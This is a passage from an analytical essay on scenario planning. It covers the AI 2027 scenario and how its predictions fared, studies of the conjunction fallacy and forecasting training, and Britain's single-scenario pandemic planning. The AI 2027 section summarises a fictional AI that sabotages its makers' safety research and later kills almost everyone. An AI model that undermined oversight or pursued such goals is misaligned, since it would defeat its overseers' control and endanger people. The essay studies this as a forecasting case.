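The 7 does not mean a 70% probability. Martin warns that a scenario that continues existing trends is not necessarily more than 50% likely. In the discussion, weak versions of the story seem very likely and an especially bad version seems less likely, and it isn't clear which of them the 7 refers to. Martin describes the direct harm as very low, so the severity score of 2 is hard to read as a 20% chance of catastrophe, even though a 10 means certain catastrophe. Multiplying these scores together or putting them into the formula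 above would be a mistake.

The baseline doesn't fit every story equally well, either. In Martin's baseline, the advantages of large scale push many industries towards a few big firms, but "Misaligned Metrics" depends on unrestrained competition among many small ones. Martin recognises that current trends make this less plausible. The next story in the report has a single company dominating the industry, so the two stories can't describe the same world, though both can be worth studying.

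Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall, because wars have caused enormous destruction before and one can see how particular technologies would make them more likely. Decay seemed more plausible than war but less severe, and totalitarianism seemed less plausible than war. This ranking depends on one person's judgement, but others can challenge it point by point because Martin wrote out the stories, the assumptions and the reasons for the scores.

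### The case for one long story

Martin's stories are each a few pages long at most. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a single, longer story, almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By March AI can do the company's programming, and by the end of the year it far surpasses people at every mental task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging their safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they pause for a few months and switch to a safer design, and the American AI does what its makers intended.

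The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 exercises in which players acted out the events, and got comments from more than 100 people. They wanted the story to be accurate, and they argue that writing it out in full shows them connections they would otherwise have missed.

Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the drafts in a livelier style, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the story, freely downloadable models are a year or two behind the leading companies' models, as they were at the time of writing. But the leap to superintelligence also takes a year or two. By the time the free models reach the level at which the leap began, the leap is over, so they matter much less than many people assume. Someone who wrote separate vignettes about free models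 and rapid progress might never have noticed this.

The team also learned from a story they failed to write. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland said they had tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which solving the safety problem took much longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it needed too much cooperation between governments. The attempt applied AI Impacts' test to a safe outcome. In the ending they published, humanity gets through partly by luck. The failure shows how much the team's hopes depended on the safety problem being quick to solve, though it doesn't prove that a longer pause is impossible.

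Writing in detail also forced the team to commit to specific outcomes. They did not know what goals a superintelligent AI would have, so they listed several hypotheses and chose one, in which things that are useful for almost any purpose become goals the AI values for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Lifland acknowledged the trade-off, since vague statements are more likely to be true. Choosing the likeliest development every month also makes a story too calm. If there is a 3% chance of some extraordinary event each month, a writer who works this way will always leave it out, but the chance that at least one such event happens over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few extraordinary events for this reason, although adding one would have given critics a very unlikely event to point at.

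A long story is also hard to change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The team could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but moving the main events by a year would have meant rewriting most of the text, so they kept 2027.

A long narrative also has a baseline, in the sense of shared background conditions. The two endings share almost everything up to the committee's vote, including the theft, the speed of progress and China's position a few months behind. If all of that has a 5% chance, and racing on then has a 60% chance, the two endings have chances of 3% and 2% (invented figures again). A reader who compares only the endings may think the future depends on one vote, when most of the uncertainty lies in the story they share.

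### Critics and replies

The scenario attracted much attention. The American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview a month later, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cites a Guardian article. Gary Marcus, a retired professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, dismissed it as fiction. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, objected that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, and that the world's enormous inertia would delay any complete transformation of society.

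Marcus's description is literally correct, but it applies to every scenario and doesn't identify a step that couldn't happen. Murray's objection is more useful because it does. In the story, governments, armies and factories all adopt the new technology very fast. Someone who believes they would take ten years can accept the rest and still reject the ending.

The people who worked on the forecasts also disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped with the supporting forecast of dates, expected AI that could outperform the best human programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the rest of the team expected. A single storyline could not show that range, although the supporting documents could.

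Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, and call it impossible but still worth attempting. They offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios and said that concrete predictions would let people see years later who had been right. Lifland said they included the second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their mode, not their median. Readers had evidently taken the title as a point forecast, and a date in the title of a vivid story may encourage that reading however carefully the writers qualify it.

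### How the dated claims have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the story with what had happened. Some of the results were:

| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents that run errands struggle to win wide use in mid-2025 | Correct |
| AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 74.5% |
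| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data. They were using *AI 2027* as a baseline in the sense of a reference case, stretching the story's intervals to get new dates, which would be impossible with a vignette that had no dates. In the story, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, so it begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, which puts the leap between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August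 2027 to the end of 2028.

The single percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging all fifteen gives 75% even on the February data, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. They were also grading their own predictions, and they conceded that some of the successes were easy because the claims were already true when they published. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on claims about whether an AI really shares its makers' aims. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that such claims can't be graded until something goes wrong, whereas revenue and test scores are easy to grade.

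*Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside review by Observer, similarly found that AI agents had disappointed as consumer products but made enormous advances in programming and research, much as the scenario had described.

The team's own forecasts moved a long way in both directions. *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025 by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, put full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Newspapers reported this as a retreat in January 2026. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had seen faster progress than they expected, and their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

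The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even the boldest version of their model. They all now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

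This evidence supports the central idea of *AI 2027*, that AI would soon greatly speed up AI research, better than it supports the story's details. It also rests on a rough estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the bottom of that range the five-month lead would probably disappear. Several of the scenario's claims can be checked at the end of 2026, such as a 30% rise in the stock market that year. The scenario places China's theft of a model and the automation of all programming in early 2027.

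The new forecasts have again led people to confuse a possibility with a baseline. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than this, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

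## Whether writing scenarios improves judgement

Mowshowitz worries that people start to treat a possible future as the expected one. This fits with what psychologists have known since the early 1980s, that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than a bare description does. Scenario planners expect their stories to also help, by making people less sure of one future and more willing to prepare for others. Researchers have tested both ideas, and the results depend a good deal on whether they measured people's probability estimates, their confidence or their choice of plan.

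### Why added detail makes an event seem likelier

A flood caused by an earthquake can't be likelier than a flood from any cause, because every flood of the first kind also belongs to the second. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated this with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The description suits a feminist much better than a bank teller, and people seem to have judged how well each statement suited Linda instead of how likely it was.

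Tversky and Kahneman then tried forecasts. In 1982 they asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Half of each group read only the outcome, and the other half read the outcome together with a possible cause. The averages (geometric means) were:

| Outcome | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
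|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The professionals, many of whom had used scenarios in their work, judged that an invasion and a diplomatic break together were more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason.

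Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance, and a break in diplomatic relations would follow 40% of the time. The chance of both is 0.4%, but someone who first thinks of the 40% may not adjust far enough downwards. In support of this explanation, Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second. Only 29% made this mistake when the age belonged to a different, unrelated man.

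Scenario writing consists largely of linking causes to effects. This is awkward because each added link makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true.

However, the experiments don't show which estimates were closer to the truth. The forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break may have given too low a figure because they never thought of Poland, while the longer version may have reminded the others of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

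### Support theory

In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published a more general explanation, called support theory. On this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. When people compare A with its alternative B,

judged probability of A = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

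If someone splits A into separate parts A₁ and A₂, the parts usually bring more evidence to mind than the single description did:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In an invented example, an adviser assigns support of 2 to "a new epidemic starts in animals" and 8 to "no such epidemic", and so puts the chance at 20%. A colleague then splits the first description into poultry, pigs and all other animals, each with support of 1.5. The total support for an epidemic is now 4.5, so its judged probability rises to 4.5/12.5, or 36%, even though the event is the same.

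In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a narrower event more likely than a broader one that includes it, whereas here they give the same event different probabilities depending on how it is described. The higher probability isn't necessarily less accurate. An adviser who had forgotten about pigs was right to raise the estimate once reminded of them.

The theory also predicts that people who judge several mutually exclusive outcomes one at a time will give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are three outcomes, each with support of 1 when named. A person judging one of them thinks of the other two only as "anything else", which may have support of only 1.2 instead of 2. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1/2.2, or about 45%, and the three add up to about 136%.

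### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

Tetlock found probabilities that added up to more than 1 when he put some of the experts from *Expert Political Judgment* through a scenario exercise, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. One question was whether Canada would break up. When Tetlock asked it in a simple form, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the possible futures into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The experts gave each branch a probability, and the average total rose to 1.58.

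The mistake was worst among the experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily. They usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, but in this exercise the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. Their openness to different possibilities probably made it easier to find something persuasive in every branch.

The usual remedy is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to 1. But this restores the original forecast only if the expert exaggerated every branch in the same proportion. Suppose a fox starts by giving break-up a 30% chance. After considering many detailed routes to break-up, the fox gives them a total of 1.19 and gives the routes to a united Canada a total of 0.90. Dividing by 2.09 makes the sum correct but leaves break-up at 57%. (Only the 2.09 is Tetlock's figure.)

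Tetlock's foxes generally did not return to their first estimates, and after the adjustment they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs, who had not become more open-minded. Collins concludes that people who recommend scenario exercises should consider that such exercises may make some forecasters worse.

The exercise is good evidence against using long lists of scenarios to produce probabilities. It is weaker evidence against scenarios like Wack's, which had no probabilities, although their readers may still form an impression of the odds.

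### A randomised trial of training

The largest trial took place in the intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament that Tetlock and Mellers's team won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial, which tested whether a short course could make people more accurate. The first year ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and began with 1,593 volunteers who submitted probabilities through a survey. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets, but the paper leaves out their results. All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average age was 36.

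The researchers randomly assigned participants to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also had people work alone, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. This produced nine groups averaging 177 people each.

Each course was given at the start of the year and took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, as Tetlock's foxes had done. Probability training taught people to look for similar past events, average several estimates and extend trends, and to avoid overconfidence, ignoring base rates and noticing only the evidence that supports their own view.

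Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts on 85 questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked, and the researchers paid them the same regardless of accuracy.

Forecasters with probability training were the most accurate, followed by those with scenario training and then those with no training. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two courses about 2.6% of the time. The next table gives average Brier scores (0 to 2, lower is better) for questions open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average over the three ways of working.

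| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training clearly reduced error only in the first week, when forecasters had the least news to go on. It lowered the average error that week by about 9%, compared with 13% for probability training, which kept helping until the end. This pattern is only suggestive, because forecasters chose which questions to answer and these averages don't adjust for that, though the researchers' main comparison does. The researchers also checked whether trained people did better only because they forecast later or updated more often, and found that training still helped.

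In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the methods that had worked best and dropped scenario training. They randomly reassigned the people who had taken it to probability training or no training. Probability training helped again over another 114 questions, even though some people in the comparison group had received scenario training the year before. The favourable result for scenario training therefore comes from one year, and nobody in the project tried to repeat it.

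The study also did not test scenario planning. Wack's team spent years studying oil exporters to work out which questions Shell should ask, while the volunteers took a 45-minute course and then answered other people's questions about the next few months. Part of the course was a warning about probabilities, so its benefit may not have come from imagining futures. Most importantly, the researchers measured accuracy and did not require the volunteers to prepare for anything.

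Good forecasting practice can leave people unprepared for an event, as one question from the first year shows. It asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual frequency for such a period, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams ended with a score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Lowering the estimate each week was still reasonable, and over many questions it would improve a forecaster's score. But even after many quiet weeks, a coast guard has just as much need to know what its crews will do if a clash happens.

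### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate an uncertain quantity. Schoemaker reported in 1993 that scenarios could reduce this overconfidence. Business students estimating quantities such as profit margins and market shares gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker's explanation was that people normally think extreme outcomes too unlikely, and a detailed story offsets this bias by making them seem likelier. If this is correct, scenarios are useful partly because of the conjunction fallacy.

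The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the subject for longer. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group and got the opposite result. Psychology students forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades, and those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than those who read none. The business students probably knew more about their subject, which may also explain part of the difference.

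Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied the question outside the classroom, in one-day workshops where American transport agencies were deciding what to build for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each participant studied one scenario, decided with a small group which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and then heard from the groups that had studied the other scenarios.

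At a seaport, experts changed their opinion of an investment, or their confidence in that opinion, in 198 of 285 cases, but their average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. A workshop at a state transport department likewise changed many individual judgements without making the experts more or less confident overall.

The experts' opinions changed according to the scenario they had studied. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable to it 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changes. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. This comparison is partly circular, because the experts who changed their minds had also voted on what was useful. Still, Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random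 within each profession, so an agency that used only one scenario could easily have pushed its advisers towards whatever that scenario favoured. People who were completely certain beforehand changed only about 37% of their judgements after studying one scenario, compared with 71% for all the experts at the port.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) also failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result in their own experiment, which they report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. They conclude that scenario planning probably doesn't work through the conjunction fallacy. They add that scenario exercises differ so much in methods and participants that one failure to reproduce a result proves little.

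The wording of the instructions may also matter. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) describes an experiment in which people in a simulated exercise chose values to represent extreme outcomes. Some had to give "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones. Only "surprising" produced more extreme values. The participants did not treat "plausible" and "probable" differently, although scenario planners usually insist that the two are distinct. A ministry that asks its staff for plausible disasters may therefore get a list of fairly likely ones.

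### When two scenarios were worse than none

Planners often give people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario so that they will expect something in between or prepare for both. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this with 68 business students at Bilkent University. The students looked at 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand, and decided how many units to make. One group received only the sales figures. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language.

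| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Scenarios increased the error by about 40%, and the students who read them also made worse production decisions. Scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either, as nearly everyone in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand could vary. The students who read scenarios still rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5, so a workshop's feedback forms are poor evidence that it improved anyone's judgement.

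The researchers had generated the sales figures at random around a steady average of 125, so a high or low final week did not help predict later sales. People tend to see a trend in such a week anyway, and the students who received scenarios did so more, apparently because they believed the scenario that matched the latest figure and ignored the other. For products with fairly steady sales, a final week 10 units above average raised the forecast by about 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them.

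The experiment's design put scenarios at a disadvantage. Nothing in the stories affected demand, so the best response was to ignore them, and the kind of change that scenario planners worry about could not happen in the next week. Still, the experiment shows that giving people two opposing scenarios won't necessarily make them consider both.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) examines forecasts that people make on the assumption that a particular scenario comes true. People made more extreme forecasts of both product demand and a stock market index when they had also seen the opposite scenario. The paper argues that a forecast for the worst case should not depend on whether someone has also read the best case. The effect could be helpful if the forecasts were too timid to begin with, but it means that the estimated damage in a worst case may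 depend on what else is in the document.

### Better choices

Studies of decisions have had more encouraging results than studies of forecasts. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions. Such ratings are weak evidence, since the students at Bilkent praised scenarios that had misled them.

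Phadnis and colleagues held their third workshop at a federal transport agency. They asked 27 experts how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings, and offered four options that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The two most flexible options together rose from 20% to 34%. Advocates of scenario planning would hope for this shift, but the workshop had no control group, and the questionnaire stated which options were more flexible. The experts may have noticed which answer the day of scenarios was meant to encourage. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, though each expert gave 13 of them.

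*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) offers the most direct comparison of scenarios and forecasts. Participants recommended how to manage a fishery, with several aims and a great deal of uncertainty, using a version of a computer tool built around either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust plans significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

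Whether that is an improvement depends on what the fishery manager wants. For people preparing for catastrophes, a robust plan is often worth its extra cost. But the participants used scenarios somebody else had prepared, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of writing them.

In a more recent trial, participants did imagine the futures themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) describes a business game in which a successful strategy eventually stopped working. Players who took part in a scenario exercise were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. Wack had met similar resistance at Shell. However, the researchers had designed the game so that players needed to switch. If the old strategy had kept working, the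 game might have shown that scenario planning distracts players and worsens their results.

### Nobody has measured preparedness

Experiments on scenario planning are still extremely rare, according to Derbyshire and colleagues, although planners have at least 23 ways of creating scenarios. Some researchers object that a laboratory is too simple to test a method whose effects depend on an organisation's people and problems. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test the parts of a complicated treatment separately and then together, and that planners could do the same. Companies have relied instead on examples like the one in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in which a scenario of a deregulated, global market led the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. This example shows that a scenario can change a decision, but not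 that companies with scenarios make better decisions than those without.

The best-established finding is that adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more probable, which has been observed among both students and professionals and on several subjects. Fair evidence also suggests that working through several scenarios makes people more willing to choose flexible or robust plans, at least on the day of the exercise. Confidence rose in some studies, fell in others and stayed the same in others, so planners shouldn't promise that scenarios will correct overconfidence.

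None of these researchers measured whether organisations that had used scenarios then coped better with a disaster. The closest evidence is a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, which found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may simply be more likely to take up scenario planning. They add that results are a poor guide to the method because so many other things affect how a decision turns out.

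A government could avoid part of this problem by running a randomised trial. It might give scenario workshops to some local authorities and ordinary planning sessions to others, wait a year, and then run the same unannounced emergency exercise in all of them. If the workshops raised the share of authorities that responded well from 40% to 60%, the trial would need about 100 authorities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The workshops must not have covered the emergency used in the exercise, since otherwise the trial would only show that people respond better to an emergency they have already considered.

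## How British pandemic planning relied on one scenario

No experiment has shown whether scenarios help a government cope with a disaster, but Britain's experience before Covid-19 shows the risk of relying on one. In 2019, its national risk assessment contained only one pandemic scenario, for influenza. The pandemic that began a few months later was caused by a coronavirus. This is the best-documented case of its kind because a public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents and hear sworn evidence examined the planning. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded in the *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

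### How a risk got onto the list

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, used to compile two classified lists, one covering domestic emergencies over five years and the other covering wider threats to national security over twenty. In 2019 it merged them into the National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 the government has also published a version for the public, the National Risk Register.

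The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released the method behind the 2019 assessment. A risk had to pass four tests:

- It was a civil emergency as the law defines one, or a serious threat to national security.
- It had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For attacks, officials could rely instead on evidence that somebody had the intent and the means, and that the country was vulnerable.
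- It could do considerable harm and would be hard to respond to.
- It represented a type of risk, because officials wanted to avoid having several scenarios with very similar consequences.

The minimum likelihood for inclusion was much the same as before. The 2014 and 2016 assessments had excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, which is also equivalent to 1 in 100,000 a year.

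The responsible department then wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Using the same kind of scenario throughout kept officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The department estimated how likely the scenario was and scored its harm from 0 to 5 on measures such as deaths, economic cost and disruption to transport. The Secretariat plotted the results on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Risks in the red area were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans could cover many of the others.

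Officials based the generic plans on the worst figure for each consequence across all the risks. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) illustrates this with four scenarios that cause 1,000, 400, 200 and 50 casualties. The largest figure comes from a flood, so planners prepare for 1,000 casualties from any cause. Like capability-based planning, this gives a government some protection against emergencies that nobody foresaw.

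The weak point was that one scenario had to represent a whole group of risks. The Cabinet Office admitted in the same document that this "can mask cumulative risk". It gave the example of animal disease, where an outbreak of foot and mouth might be unlikely but an outbreak of some exotic disease was much more likely. If ten such diseases each had an independent 3% chance of an outbreak, the chance of at least one outbreak would be 26%, but an assessment that plotted only one of the diseases would show 3%.

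### 820,000 deaths or 200

For human disease there were two scenarios, pandemic influenza and an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. Hallett compares the death tolls that officials assumed in three successive assessments:

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from an emerging infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

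The influenza scenario assumes that half the population, or 32.8 million people, fall ill and that 2.5% of them die, which gives 820,000 deaths. The disease in the other scenario kills a larger share of the people it infects but hardly spreads, so it causes 200 deaths and 2,000 other casualties.

The Department of Health had modelled the second scenario on one outbreak, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and 2003. In the 2014 version, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also released, the disease infects returning travellers, their families and close contacts, and some hospital staff. The later version had three variations for diseases that spread by other routes (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Officials had therefore considered more than one kind of new disease, but none that would spread as widely as influenza.

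Their scientific advisers had been more cautious. In 2013 an expert committee on dangerous pathogens told the department that a new infection was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. Hallett says that then using SARS as the only model was a significant error.

The scenarios also made opposite assumptions about what the government would do. The influenza scenario left out all countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus. The 2019 scenario for an emerging infection assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Neither scenario described a disease spreading across the country that tracing might still slow, so neither gave planners a reason to ask how they would test and trace millions of people.

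The rule about similar consequences is a more plausible explanation than the likelihood floor for why a coronavirus pandemic wasn't on the list. The rule allowed officials to leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a likelier one, and they assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics. The floor probably wasn't the reason. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any year, since there had been three in the twentieth century. Even if a coronavirus pandemic had been a hundred times less likely, its chance would have been 0.03% a year, 30 times the floor.

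The briefing for Hancock shows another hazard of relying on a worst case. Next to the 3% chance of any influenza pandemic, it gave a figure of 750,000 deaths, which assumed a severe one. A busy minister could easily have read the two together as a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths. Dame Deirdre Hine had warned in 2010, after reviewing the response to swine flu, that people might mistake reasonable worst-case scenarios for predictions.

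### What was missing when Covid-19 arrived

Hallett rejected the claim, made to the inquiry by several departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. She found that after SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is also caused by a coronavirus, a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable, and that leaving it out was "a fundamental error". That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. Neither earlier virus had caused a pandemic, so officials had evidence that dangerous coronaviruses could emerge but little evidence of how often one would spread around the world. Still, they only needed to think a scenario possible and serious to put it on the list, and they had enough evidence for that.

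The only national plan for a pandemic was an influenza strategy from 2011. It was meant to be adaptable, and some people summed up the thinking as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The strategy called for plans that suited a wide range of scenarios, not just the reasonable worst case. But the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

Planners assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did, and they aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. They had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that they could expand to a national scale, and they had not prepared border screening or quarantine on that scale. Nobody had worked out when a lockdown might be justified or what its consequences would be. The health service in England routinely used tracing and isolation for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but officials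 ran that programme separately from pandemic planning. Hallett thinks they could have had a system ready to expand if they had considered the two together.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have planned differently, but all three adopted the 2011 strategy, so a gap in one department's scenario carried over into the plans of all four UK countries. The Scottish government's 2018 risk assessment largely reused the British one with Scottish population figures.

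Britain may not have had a proper plan even for the small scenario. From 2008 to 2019, successive risk assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it and received only interim plans from two health agencies, a 2003 plan for SARS and a 2014 plan for MERS. Hallett is not convinced that a national plan ever existed.

### The engineers' advice and the official's defence

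In January 2021 the Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for the first outside review of its method. The Academy reported that September and recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk, to explore uncertainty and identify what else planners might need. It also advised the government to set priorities mainly by impact and how well prepared it was, giving less weight to likelihood, which is hard to estimate with confidence for every risk.

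The Royal Academy of Engineering's public account, *Building resilience*, describes 17 case studies behind the advice. They include Shell's scenarios and the four energy scenarios that Britain's electricity grid operator uses to plan investment. The case studies show that large organisations find it practical to use several scenarios, but not that those organisations came through a crisis better than others.

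Giving less weight to likelihood would have helped pandemic planning mainly if officials had also stopped discarding scenarios that resembled a likelier one. Even ranking by impact alone would have left influenza at the top and the emerging infection, with its 200 deaths, far below it. The other recommendation, to use a range of scenarios, directly addressed the reliance on a single scenario.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She told the inquiry that a government can't reasonably plan for everything, and should use good risk assessment to decide which capabilities it needs, then adapt them quickly in an emergency. Several pandemic scenarios would have taken too much work, she said, and her unit "did not realistically have the capacity". The 2016 and 2019 assessments did include a little planning for more than one scenario.

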